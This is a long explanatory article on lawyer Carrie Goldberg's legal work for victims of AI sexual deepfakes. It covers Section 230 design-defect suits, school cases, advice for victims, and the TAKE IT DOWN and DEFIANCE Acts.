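# Carrie Goldberg's advocacy for victims of AI deepfakes and synthetic sexual imagery

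## Who is Carrie Goldberg, and why are sexual deepfakes a hard legal problem?

Carrie Goldberg is an American lawyer who represents victims of stalking, sexual extortion, sexual assault and image abuse. She opened her firm, C.A. Goldberg, PLLC, in Brooklyn in January 2014 and worked mostly for free that first year, learning how to get clients' nude pictures off the internet. She told Justin Hendrix in *What Carrie Goldberg Has Learned from Suing Big Tech* (2026) that the firm had represented more than 1,000 victims by early 2026. Her 2019 book, *Nobody's Victim*, recounts some of their cases. She testified to Congress in 2021, 2024 and 2025, largely about the law that shields internet companies from lawsuits.

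Most of Goldberg's later arguments developed from a letter she wrote in November 2014, in her first substantial case against a technology company. A Brooklyn eighth-grader had sent images through an app that she trusted to make them disappear. Other people took screenshots, and the pictures spread through her school and then the borough. Goldberg, who by her own account knew nothing about product liability, wrote to the company's chief executive and investors demanding a large sum, arguing that the girl had relied on the product to do what it promised. Two days later a well-known Silicon Valley lawyer phoned on the company's behalf, and the case resolved quickly.

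The eighth-grader's pictures were real, and they were nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images, real or synthetic, shared without the consent of the person shown. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI, and the ones that reach Goldberg's firm are sexual. A nudify app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

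With AI, an abuser no longer needs a real intimate picture that somebody took, received or stole. In November 2024 Goldberg told Clare Duffy of CNN that a person now needs only "a human form to be a victim". *Deepfakes & AI*, an unsigned page from her firm, C.A. Goldberg, PLLC, makes the same point and adds that the firm's deepfake clients used to be mainly celebrities and public figures but now include private people and even children. An earlier unsigned alert from the firm, written soon after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, dates the change to the previous two years, when the technology became simple enough for anyone to use. The firm gives no numbers, and both pages invite new clients, so they are evidence of one practice's caseload, not of how common the abuse is. Still, the targets in the year before the CNN interview ranged from Taylor Swift to high school girls.

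### Four possible defendants

A victim of a sexual deepfake can seek redress from the person who made the image, the person who shared it, the platform that hosts it, or the company that supplied the tool, but faces a different obstacle with each.

The person who makes a deepfake is the obvious culprit but often the hardest to find, because the image may not reveal who made it. Even when the victim knows, the maker may be a classmate with no money to pay a judgment. Goldberg says her firm has "a bunch of cases" of children doing this to other children. When she spoke to CNN, some states also had no criminal statute against making or sharing explicit deepfakes of adults, and Congress did not pass the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act until 2025.

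People who share an image at least do so from an account, but there may be hundreds of them, and stopping one does not remove the copies. A criminal law does not necessarily help a victim sue, either. In *Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2021), Goldberg gave the House the example of New York's stalking statute. It includes no private right of action, which would let victims sue under the statute itself without waiting for a prosecutor. They have to fit the facts into an older civil claim such as negligence.

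Goldberg is interested in platforms largely because they can remove a picture everywhere on their service and can pay damages. Lawyers in injury cases mostly work for a share of the winnings, so they need a defendant with assets. Goldberg estimates that losing one such case costs her firm over a million dollars in time. In *Written Testimony of Carrie Goldberg* (2025), she told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the companies she sues raise two main defenses: that they did not know about the particular client, abuser or picture, and that Section 230 protects them.

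That leaves the toolmaker, which may never host the image and can blame the customer for misusing its product. In its alert, the firm asked for victims willing to try "pioneering litigation" against the makers and distributors of nudify apps, which suggests there was little precedent. Ashley St. Clair's suit against xAI, the company behind the image generator Grok, is Goldberg's current test of whether a toolmaker can be held liable.

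### How Section 230 works

The US Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a court held an online bulletin board liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because the operator moderated the board. Lawmakers worried that the ruling would discourage companies from moderating, so they gave online services immunity from this kind of liability and expected them to police themselves. Goldberg believes the services accepted the immunity but failed to do so.

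Under the operative sentence, no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". Courts break this into three conditions:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service. Almost any website or app qualifies.
2. The claim rests on information that somebody else provided.
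3. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information, which in practice means faulting it for a publisher's decisions: what to post, alter, leave up or take down.

If all three hold, the claim fails, whatever the plaintiff calls it. Suppose a man posts a deepfake of his former girlfriend on a forum, the forum ignores her complaints, and she sues it for negligence. Section 230 bars the suit because the forum is an interactive computer service, the man supplied the picture, and she is suing over the forum's failure to remove it. Section 230 has exceptions, including copyright and some federal sex-trafficking claims, but a typical deepfake case does not fit either one well.

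The timing of a Section 230 defense matters nearly as much as the legal test. A defendant usually raises it in a motion to dismiss, before discovery, when each side must hand over its documents. Goldberg calls this a Catch-22 because judges dismiss her clients' cases for lacking specific facts about what a company knew, and only discovery would have produced those facts.

### Suing over the design

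Goldberg tries to get around the statute by arguing that the third condition isn't met, and, where she can, that the second isn't either. A design-defect claim alleges that a product is unreasonably dangerous because of how its maker designed it. She told the senators that if a car's brakes fail, the injured driver need not prove that the manufacturer knew about the fault and meant to hurt that driver. She wants courts to treat an app the same way, and to focus on what the company built instead of what its users wrote.

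She first tried this in court for Matthew Herrick, whose former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent strangers to his home and workplace expecting sex. Over ten months, more than 1,400 men came. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about 50 times and received only automatic replies. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), an essay drawn partly from her book, Goldberg explains that she chose not to sue over any words in the fake profiles. She argued instead that Grindr had released a defective product, because it could not identify and exclude abusive users. She wrote that because Grindr had millions of users and a feature for arranging meetings in person, it was an "arithmetic certainty" that some users would be stalkers and rapists.

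Federal trial judge Valerie Caproni dismissed the case in January 2018, and three appeal judges agreed in the Second Circuit's *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019). They found all three conditions met. Grindr was an interactive computer service, as Herrick's side had conceded. The claims rested on someone else's information, because the former boyfriend wrote the profiles and messages and the location data came from his phone (Herrick had closed his own account in 2015). The claims also treated Grindr as a publisher, since the missing safety features mattered only because they would have made fake profiles harder to post or easier to remove. The judges called the matching and location features "neutral assistance", equally available to honest users and abusers. The failure-to-warn claim had a further problem unrelated to Section 230, because a warning to Herrick would not have stopped his former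 boyfriend from using the app.

In Goldberg's usual, simpler account of the loss, Caproni reasoned that everything counted as user content because none of this would have happened without the malicious user. That "but-for" test would immunize almost anything. The passage from Caproni that the appeal judges adopted is narrower. It ties each missing safety feature to the posting or removal of profiles, so it might not cover a design flaw that caused harm in some other way. The order is also a summary order, which has no precedential effect, although Goldberg says it has been very influential.

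Her theory did better in Oregon. A.M. was eleven in 2014 when Omegle, a website that paired strangers at random for video and text chat, connected her with a man in his late thirties. He coerced her into sending him sexual images for three years. Omegle argued that her complaint, however it was labeled, was about its failure to monitor what users said to each other. In *A.M. v. Omegle.com, LLC* (2022), Judge Michael Mosman disagreed, concluding that Omegle could have met the duty A.M. wanted to impose on it without reviewing, editing or withdrawing anyone's content, for instance by not matching minors with adults. The pairing also took place before either person had sent anything.

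Mosman relied on *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 decision of the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Oregon. The parents alleged that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive at over 100 miles an hour. The court let the suit proceed because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was separate from any role it had in publishing messages.

Goldberg says that "the exact same theories" failed against Grindr and succeeded against Omegle, but the facts differed in a way that probably mattered. Herrick's abuser had to write fake profiles before Grindr could send anyone to Herrick's door, while Omegle could pair a child with an adult without any user writing anything.

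The win was also limited, because a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true on a motion to dismiss. Mosman decided only that the four design and warning claims could proceed. He dismissed two other claims for good and two more, including the federal sex-trafficking claim, with permission to replead. After A.M. amended her complaint, Mosman dismissed only one of her claims in a second *A.M. v. Omegle.com LLC* opinion, and Goldberg says a trafficking claim was among those that survived. The firm then obtained about 60,000 documents from Omegle. Omegle settled and shut down in November 2023, while depositions were under way, so no jury decided whether its design was defective.

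Omegle cited *Doe v. Twitter*, in which a California court rejected a design claim over the spread of child sexual abuse material. Mosman accepted in the 2022 opinion that the cases were different, because Twitter could have met its supposed duty only by interfering with what users posted. A deepfake victim who sues a host for leaving a picture up looks much more like Doe than like A.M. The design theory seems a better fit for the company whose tool produced the picture, because that company made its design choices before there was any image to publish.

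### The objection, and Goldberg's reply

Critics say that these are publisher claims under another name. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, wrote in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Important Section 230 Ruling from the Second Circuit* (2019) that Herrick's lawyers had styled the case as product liability to get around an "obvious" immunity. He made the argument more fully after the Oregon ruling, in the same blog's *Omegle Denied Section 230 Dismissal*. If Omegle matched a child with an adult but gave them no way to communicate, he argued, nothing bad could happen to the child, so the harm must come from what the adult said and showed, which is third-party content. Goldman also thought Mosman was far too casual about redesign. Separating children from adults means checking ages, which costs money, drives users away, creates privacy risks and still lets some children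 through.

Goldberg replies that the harms in her cases come from product features and infrastructure, which executives choose "in a boardroom" rather than through content moderation. She told Hendrix that she accepts Section 230 as a defense to defamation and other claims about speech, but objects when judges stretch it to cover a company's own conduct. In 2021, she responded to the fear that narrower immunity would expose companies to too many lawsuits. She said that losing immunity does not make anyone liable, because plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims, and that weak cases would still fail early.

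Goldman's thought experiment shows that A.M.'s injury depended on what a user did, which Mosman never denied. Much of the disagreement comes from judges asking different questions. Under *Lemmon*, Mosman asked where the company's duty came from, and a duty not to pair children with adult strangers can exist even if the injury happens through a conversation. The Second Circuit judges asked how the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm, and found that it would have worked by keeping content off the app.

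Judges have continued to disagree about it. Bloomberg Government's *Tech's Online Content Shield Dented by Product Liability Claims* reported that, a week before the Oregon opinion, a federal judge in Texas rejected a similar design claim against Snap over a teacher who groomed a student. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled against another of Goldberg's clients, a 15-year-old whom Grindr had matched with adult men, so it is risky to read *Omegle* as a general rule about apps that pair children with adults.

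The theory has nonetheless spread beyond her firm. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 suits over social media addiction continue, though Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026) notes that the judges did not say whether Section 230 bars them. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the judges held that the statute provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit. The technology writer Mike Masnick, in a post included in Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230*, called this a huge loss for platforms because the law's main benefit was getting bad cases dismissed early. Meta is still making Goldman's argument. When it asked a Los Angeles judge to overturn a verdict for a young woman, it contended that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section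 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

Goldberg still cannot tell a new client whether a judge will let a case past the first motion. She told Hendrix that some of her strongest cases have lost on Section 230, while others have proceeded even though the company had a better argument that the claim concerned content.

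## What did Goldberg advise after the Taylor Swift deepfakes and the cases in schools?

In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X (formerly Twitter). The most widely shared ones showed her nude in a football stadium, a reference to her relationship with a Kansas City Chiefs player. Aboulafia and Torek (2024), in *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Show What’s Coming Next In Gender and Tech*, wrote that the images stayed on X for about 17 hours, and that many came down largely because her fans reported them in large numbers. The New York Sun's *Taylor Swift Weighs Response as AI-Generated Nudes of the Pop Star* reported more than 27 million views in 19 hours, while Sarnoff (2024), in *Taylor Swift and No AI Fraud Act*, cited a New York Times report that a single post passed 47 million before X suspended the account. X said it was removing every image it had identified,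 suspended several accounts and blocked all searches for Swift's name until January 30, but people still shared the pictures on other sites.

After the Swift deepfakes spread, Goldberg said she had seen more children and other non-celebrities fall victim over the previous decade (Burga, 2024, *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Highlight the Need for New Legal Protections*, Time). She said the country had made progress in banning the distribution of nude images, but "now deepfakes are sort of filling in that gap". She also objected to blaming victims, saying "all they've done is exist", since nobody can stop other people from taking their photograph.

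Less famous victims could not count on the response Swift got. In Scientific American's *Tougher AI Policies Could Protect Taylor Swift—And Everyone Else—From Deepfakes*, the social media influencer Caryn Marjorie said that she had repeatedly reported an account that was posting deepfakes of her, but that the account stayed online.

### Whom should Swift have sued?

Goldberg told Burga who might be liable: the search engine that returns links for "How do I make a deepfake", the products "which exist just for malicious purposes", the person who uses one, and the viewers who share the result. Some of these are much easier to hold liable than others. A search engine, for instance, has an obvious Section 230 defense because it links to other people's sites.

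Goldberg told The New York Sun that the images were "the most violent deepfaking this firm has seen in the last 10 years". She said the only way to tackle the problem at scale was to "hold the companies that manufacture and distribute the deepfake products themselves liable". She called Apple's App Store and Google Play "the most pernicious predator when it comes to deepfakes" because they profit from the technology. The Sun presented these remarks as a call for criminal liability, but she said only "liable" in the quoted remarks, and her own cases against technology companies are civil.

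Goldberg also posted possible legal arguments for Swift on X. Aboulafia and Torek mention the posts but don't say what the arguments were. Mind Matters' *Taylor Swift and the Looming Threat of Deepfakes*, drawing on a USA Today article, reported her view that a Swift lawsuit would probably have to focus on the AI companies. This is a second-hand paraphrase, but it fits what she told the Sun. The view also makes sense because nobody knew who had made the images, and X could invoke Section 230.

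Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, disagreed in the same Sun article. She thought Swift could sue for "false light", a privacy claim that often covers manipulated photographs, and that the right person to sue was whoever made the images. She did not think platforms used overwhelmingly for lawful expression should be held responsible for them. Her approach protects lawful speech, but it leaves a victim with no one to sue until somebody identifies the maker.

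Goldberg's approach has a different weakness in that her argument is stronger against nudify apps than against general image generators. It is hard to think of a harmless reason to undress a stranger in a photograph, but a general image generator has many harmless uses. Aboulafia and Torek cite evidence that a free text-to-image generator produced the Swift pictures, at least in part, so Swift would probably have had to show which safeguard was missing and why the company should have added it.

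### Classmates and nudify apps

By the spring of 2024, boys in several states had run photographs of female classmates through nudify apps. Some used prom pictures and shared the results in the lunchroom, on the school bus or in group chats, The New York Times' *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (2024) reported.

It is hard to say how common this is. In On with Kara Swisher's *Deepfake abuse panel, featuring Laurie Segall* (2026), the host cited one survey in which one in eight teenagers personally knew a victim, and another, of roughly 550 American teenagers, in which a third said that someone had made and shared such an image of them. The two figures can't both be right for teenagers in general, because if a third were victims, more than one in eight would presumably know one.

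Goldberg said on the same program that deepfakes had reached middle schools within about the last year. Many of the young offenders she sees think they are playing a prank. When caught, they usually say they barely showed the picture to anybody and never posted it online. Goldberg doesn't find this reassuring, because "these things find a way to get published".

Goldberg does think the threat of prosecution can change teenagers' behavior. Asked how enforcement of the new federal law might affect them, she said "they'll get the memo that this is illegal". She based this on her experience with real intimate images shared without consent. When she started her firm, three states had criminal laws against sharing such images. Now all 50 do, and she says the number of offenders her firm saw fell quickly. In Osano's *TAKE IT DOWN*, a 2025 podcast interview, she explained that people without money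 don't much fear a lawsuit but do fear jail.

The evidence is weaker than she makes it sound, because one firm's caseload can't separate the effects of changes that happened over the same period. In the Osano interview she also described other changes from that time, such as Google letting people remove NCII sites from search results and social media companies banning the material. Teenagers may also respond differently from jilted adults. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist on the Swisher panel, had "very mixed feelings" about criminalizing a 13-year-old and wanted schools to teach the ethics and consequences first. Segall, a journalist who had investigated a large deepfake site, asked how boys that age could know it was wrong when social media kept showing them nudify apps.

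Goldberg puts little of the responsibility on parents. When the Osano host wondered why anyone would let a child use Omegle, she replied that there is "just no way to control our kids on the internet". In these interviews she says much more about companies than about what schools should teach. On Swisher's program, she condemned Apple and Google for offering nudify apps in the App Store and Google Play for years while pretending not to think the apps were harmful. Swisher noted that Google says it doesn't allow apps with sexual content, that Apple prohibits "overtly sexual" material, and that both companies have disabled store searches for "nudify".

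C.A. Goldberg, PLLC focused on the same targets in its alert asking victims of nudify apps to come forward. The "distributors" mentioned there seem to include the app stores, given what Goldberg told the Sun. The firm describes an investigation in the alert but doesn't name any apps or announce a lawsuit.

### When a school ignores a report

Goldberg told Osano that she was representing 40 families in a "middle of the country" state, where boys had made deepfakes of many high school girls. She did not name the school or the state. Her firm does not appear to have filed a lawsuit over deepfakes at any school. The work may still have produced results, since she said in the same interview that the public never hears about some of her biggest victories because they "just get quietly resolved".

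Other lawyers have sued schools, and one route is Title IX, the federal ban on sex discrimination in education. It applies to schools that receive federal money. Under a 1999 Supreme Court decision, a school can owe damages when one student sexually harasses another, but the victim has to prove several things:

- An official with authority to act actually knew about the harassment.
- The school responded with "deliberate indifference", meaning that its response was clearly unreasonable.
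- The harassment was so severe, pervasive and offensive that it denied her equal access to education.
- The school had substantial control over both the harasser and the setting.

A written report to the principal is strong evidence that the school knew. A girl who stops going to class because boys are passing around fake nudes of her has a good argument that she lost access to her education. It may be harder to prove that the school had control if the boys made and exchanged everything at home on their own phones, so it matters whether anyone showed the pictures at school. Since a 2022 Supreme Court ruling on similar statutes, many lower courts have also refused to award damages for emotional distress under Title IX, and distress is often the main injury.

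Two former students at Syracuse High School in Utah brought a claim of this kind in October 2026, alleging that boys shared nude and fake photos of them and that the school did little about it. The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026) reported their allegation that the principal told one girl and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives". If a jury believed that, it would be evidence of knowledge and indifference. In Indiana, parents represented by the Indianapolis firm Cohen & Malad sued Bishop Luers, a Catholic school, over its response to fake pornography of their daughters, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Parents say daughters were victims of fake porn, sue school*.

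Goldberg has made a related argument about an employer. She told Osano about a client whose former boyfriend, an IT worker at the same company, played a naked video of her during a Zoom call with about 900 colleagues. He had also scheduled emails that would send stills from the video to more than a thousand people. By Goldberg's account, the judge let her pursue the company over the emails even if it could not have foreseen the video, because the call had put it on notice that he might do more. The law for schools is different, but a school that ignores a tip has also been put on notice.

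Families allege roughly that against Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania. They sued in federal court in June 2026, and Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reported that the defendants also included several unnamed AI companies. Goldberg has no known role in the case, and Pennsylvania doesn't match her description of where her 40 families live. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarizes the latest version of the complaint, which 13 students and 18 parents filed on November 23. They allege that two boys used yearbooks, school photos, social media and FaceTime chats to make about 350 sexual deepfakes of at least 59 girls. They say that the school received an anonymous tip in November 2023 but neither reported it nor investigated properly, and that the boys continued until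 at least May 2024. According to the complaint, both boys pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 59 felony counts.

The school and the AI companies face different claims. The case against the school depends on the months after the tip, when it could perhaps have prevented many of the images. WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the school asked the court in July to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had met its legal duties. The claim against the AI companies concerns the tools they supplied, and the reported allegations do not include a similar warning to them.

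The families call those companies "John Doe AI Companies 1-10", a placeholder that lets plaintiffs sue before they know a defendant's name. Finding the names may be difficult. Amir Ghavi, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Scientific American that forensic work can't always prove which software produced an image. The boys' phones and accounts may be better evidence than the pictures.

### What a victim can do

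"There's not much that victims can do to prevent this," Goldberg told CNN in November 2024. Her advice, which Duffy published from that interview, covers what to do afterwards, starting with taking a screenshot. Most people want the image gone immediately, but Goldberg pointed out that anyone who may want to report a crime needs evidence, and a successful removal request can erase that evidence. A screenshot that includes the web address, account name and date is more useful than the picture alone, which may not show who posted it.

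Taking screenshots needs more care when the victim is a child. Duffy noted that laws on child sexual abuse material typically cover AI-generated sexual images of children, but did not adapt the screenshot advice accordingly. Possessing such material is generally a crime, and there is no general exemption for parents or teachers collecting proof. It is safer for them to write down web addresses and usernames, leave the phone as it is, and ask the police how to preserve the images.

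Goldberg next advised victims to use the removal forms from companies such as Google, Meta and Snapchat. Each form covers only that company's services, and Google's search form removes a search result but leaves the picture on the site that hosts it. Pictures also spread faster than one person can report them. Segall interviewed an artist with fewer than 3,000 followers who searched her own name one evening and found a few listings for deepfakes of herself. When she searched again, there were more, and eventually they appeared above her own work.

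Two free services, StopNCII.org for adults and Take It Down for people who were under 18 in the image, help stop copies from spreading. The victim's device computes a digital fingerprint of the image, and participating companies look for matches, so the victim never has to upload the image. This works only if companies join, and in August 2024 a group of senators was still urging nearly a dozen, including X and Discord, to do so. A fingerprint also matches only copies of the same image, so an abuser can get around it by generating a new deepfake from the same photograph.

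The removal rules have changed since Goldberg gave this advice. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is separate from the service with the same name, now requires platforms to give people a way to request removal and to act on valid requests within 48 hours. Federal enforcement began in May 2026. Goldberg told Swisher she appreciated that the request process must be easy, ideally letting victims report an image on the platform itself. The deadline also gives victims a reason to record exactly when they sent each request.

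The screenshot was meant for a police report, but a report may achieve nothing, even where a criminal law applies. Adam Dodge, who trains people to deal with technology-enabled abuse, told Burga that police lacked the training and staff to pursue anonymous attackers. Goldberg herself went to the police in 2013, after a man she had dated threatened her and sent her naked pictures of herself that he claimed judges and colleagues had also received. The police referred her to family court, where the judge told her that her former boyfriend had a First Amendment right to post the pictures.

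Goldberg told Osano what a lawyer can and can't do for victims, though Duffy's article does not list hiring one among the steps. Sometimes a letter is enough. Her firm once wrote to a man who was threatening to publish intimate images of his girlfriend, and later learned from his diary that he had already been reading Goldberg's website and talking himself out of it. A lawsuit is much harder on the victim, and Goldberg called the process a trauma of its own. She tells clients who want justice that she cannot get it for them, although she may be able to get them money.

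## Which laws help victims, and where does Goldberg find them inadequate?

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* made it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, real or synthetic, and required platforms to remove them when the person depicted asks. The criminal ban took effect when President Trump signed the Act on May 19, 2025, and the removal rule took effect a year later. In an unsigned guide, Goldberg's firm, C.A. Goldberg, called the Act "a long overdue win" but doubted that it would do enough.

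### What the Act makes a crime

The Act's term for a sexual deepfake is a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered by technological means, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published the image online without her consent and either meant to harm her or did harm her. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count. Prosecutors must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and doesn't depict something she voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting.

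If the person is a minor, prosecutors don't have to prove harm or lack of consent. They must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody. The maximum prison terms are:

| Offense | Adult depicted | Minor depicted |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a deepfake | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
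| Threatening to publish a deepfake | 18 months | 30 months |

The firm's guide gives a maximum sentence of three years for all offenders, which is wrong for images of adults. It also says the Act covers images "shared or created" without consent, but the Act does not make creating one a crime. A man who makes a deepfake and keeps it on his phone violates the Act only if he threatens to publish it. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, a long critique by law professor Jess Miers, makes the same mistake about creation.

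Goldberg expects the threat of prosecution to deter teenagers, but it is unclear how much of their behavior the Act covers. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress, notes that the Act does not define "publish". A court could decide that sending a picture to one person in a direct message isn't publishing, although at least one federal court took a broader view in interpreting another part of the same communications statute. The Act also may not cover a boy who passes his phone around at lunch, because he may not have used an online service.

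Prosecutors have started to use the Take It Down Act. Samantha Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reported that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against many victims. His sentence is a poor guide to what an ordinary offender will get, because it covered several crimes and the Act allows at most three years for any one offense.

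### The 48-hour removal rule

A platform must remove an intimate image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most, after it receives a valid request. The request must be in writing and include:

- the signature of the person depicted, or of someone she has authorized to act for her;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual, with any relevant details;
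- contact information.

The rule applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry users' content, and to sites that regularly publish or host NCII. It excludes email and broadband providers and most sites whose operators choose the content themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, tells platforms in its business guidance to accept requests from people without accounts. It also recommends giving each request an identifying number, which would make a missed deadline easier to prove.

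The removal section refers only to "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal section also uses the term "digital forgery". The Congressional Research Service warns that a court might therefore conclude that platforms have to remove only real images. The opposite reading seems better, since Congress defined a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction and the FTC tells platforms that the rule covers deepfakes, but the courts have the final say.

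On May 19, 2026, the FTC (2026) began enforcement and opened a website for complaints. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X. Within days the FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that had nudify tools and appeared to have no process for requesting removal. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, slightly more than the $50,000 in the firm's guide.

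FTC staff wrote in the nudify letters that they were not formally finding that anyone had broken the law. A nudify company could also meet this demand by adding a removal form and continue digitally undressing people in photographs. In September the agency was still inviting complaints about missed deadlines, in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act so far, though it may have unannounced investigations.

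### What Goldberg's firm thinks is missing

The firm mainly complains that victims still cannot sue a platform for damages when it leaves an image up. The Act contains no private right of action, and the government keeps any penalty the FTC wins. A victim can receive money under the Act only if prosecutors convict the offender, in which case the court must order restitution.

The firm also objects that the Act leaves Section 230 in place, which may be a bigger problem than the guide suggests. The firm assumes that the FTC, at least, can penalize a platform that ignores a removal request. But according to the Congressional Research Service, a platform could argue that Section 230 blocks the FTC's case too, because the Act doesn't say how the two laws fit together. The FTC could reply that Congress implicitly made an exception. The FTC probably has the better argument, because it would be strange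 for Congress to create a removal duty that nobody could enforce.

Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges, so prosecutors could in theory charge a platform that knowingly publishes NCII. Miers thinks a removal request might give the platform the necessary knowledge. The Act provides a separate defense for companies that merely give access to someone else's network, but few courts have interpreted it.

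A deepfake can have two victims, because the abuser may put one woman's face on another woman's body. The firm doubts that the Act protects the second woman, and the text largely confirms this. Congress defined an identifiable person as someone who appears at least partly in the image and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature is displayed with it. A birthmark can be enough, and presumably a tattoo can too, but the Act does not protect a woman whose body nobody could recognize.

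Adult performers have a further problem if the abuser took the body from a commercial video, because the defendant can say that the performer voluntarily exposed it in a commercial setting. Miers fears that courts could read this condition to deny protection to anyone who has ever sold sexual content, even when the image at issue is nonconsensual. But the condition appears only in the criminal section, so a recognizable performer could still ask a platform to remove the picture.

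In its guide, the firm also criticizes the Act for not defining the "reasonable efforts" a platform must make to find and remove "any known identical copies" after receiving a valid request. The FTC has since told platforms that victims don't have to report each duplicate and that the 48-hour deadline also applies to copies. It suggests matching digital fingerprints to stop removed images from reappearing, but doesn't require this or set a standard for an adequate search.

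The word "identical" may leave a bigger gap than "reasonable". It arguably excludes a cropped picture as well as a new deepfake of the same person. The firm says platforms must also try to stop "reposts", but the Act doesn't clearly require them to watch for later uploads. Eric Goldman, who added his own comments to Miers's article, describes a possible endless loop in which a user reposts the same image after each removal and the platform waits for another request.

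Finally, the firm doubts that the FTC can enforce the Act after the Trump administration's budget cuts. The agency has shown attention to the issue by sending letters to 27 companies, but it may not have the staff to investigate thousands of complaints. The firm also distrusts the White House's interest in enforcement, and quotes Trump telling Congress that he would use the bill himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". Miers shares this worry and predicts that the FTC will spare X because of Elon Musk's ties to Trump. X did receive Ferguson's reminder, but the reminder carried no penalty.

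Goldberg herself has sounded more positive than the guide about the request process and the criminal penalties. The two views are compatible because a law can frighten individual abusers while doing little to make companies pay.

### Could the removal rule be too strong?

Miers and Goldman think the rule will lead platforms to remove lawful material. A platform has 48 hours to find the image, work out who is in it, and decide whether it is intimate and whether the sender consented. Deleting everything that anyone reports takes much less work. The Act encourages this by protecting platforms that remove material in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the image no way to appeal.

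They compare the TAKE IT DOWN Act with copyright law, which requires anyone sending a removal notice to declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have authority to send it, and which lets people sue over bogus notices. The Act has neither safeguard, so a person who lies in a request may face no penalty under it. But copying those rules would probably not stop many people from lying. Goldman admits that the right to sue over false copyright notices has been "a complete failure" and that he knows of no perjury prosecutions.

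Miers gives the example of an AI video of Trump kissing Musk's feet. The Act would not require a platform to remove it, because it shows neither nudity nor sexual conduct. She fears that platforms will remove such content anyway to avoid trouble with the FTC, and Goldman notes that the agency might bring a case over a single missed request. The Act also doesn't exempt encrypted messaging services, which cannot see the images they would have to find.

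The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigned for years to make NCII a crime, has similar objections. It welcomed the criminal penalties but warned that the removal rule could be misused and might give victims false hope. It also criticized an exception for people who publish intimate images of themselves. A man who appears in a sex video with his former girlfriend could argue that the exception allows him to post it, and the same wording applies to deepfakes.

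Goldberg answers critics of narrowing Section 230 by saying that weak cases would fail early. That answer doesn't work for removal requests, because nobody has to convince a judge before a platform deletes a picture. A better defense of the rule is that a platform can restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake, but can't recall a deepfake that thousands of people have already saved. This is a good reason for fast removal, but not for denying the uploader an appeal afterwards.

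### Suing the person responsible

Congress gave victims a federal civil claim in 2022, when it renewed the Violence Against Women Act. A person depicted in an intimate image can sue whoever disclosed it without her consent, and can ask for money or a court order to stop the disclosure. She can choose a fixed $150,000 instead of proving her losses, which helps because it is hard to put a dollar amount on humiliation.

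It is unclear whether this claim covers deepfakes, because the 2022 law refers to the intimate body parts "of an identifiable individual", and the body in a deepfake may belong to someone else or to no real person. The Congressional Research Service sees arguments both ways. When Congress addressed digital forgeries in 2025, it did not add them to the 2022 claim, perhaps because it wanted to exclude them. But it also treated them as a type of intimate image, which might mean the 2022 law already covered them.

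The DEFIANCE Act would settle the question by giving victims an explicit right to sue over sexual digital forgeries. Senators introduced it in January 2024, days after the Taylor Swift deepfakes spread. Its sponsors say it would cover people who knowingly produce, distribute or solicit the forgeries, or who possess them with intent to distribute. It would therefore go further than the 2022 claim, which requires disclosure. Victims could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the forgery was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

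The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026 and sent it to the House. If the House does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would fix only part of what Goldberg's firm complains about. A victim would have a clear claim against a classmate or former boyfriend, but not against a platform that only hosted the picture, because the bill does not repeal Section 230.

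### New York and Minnesota

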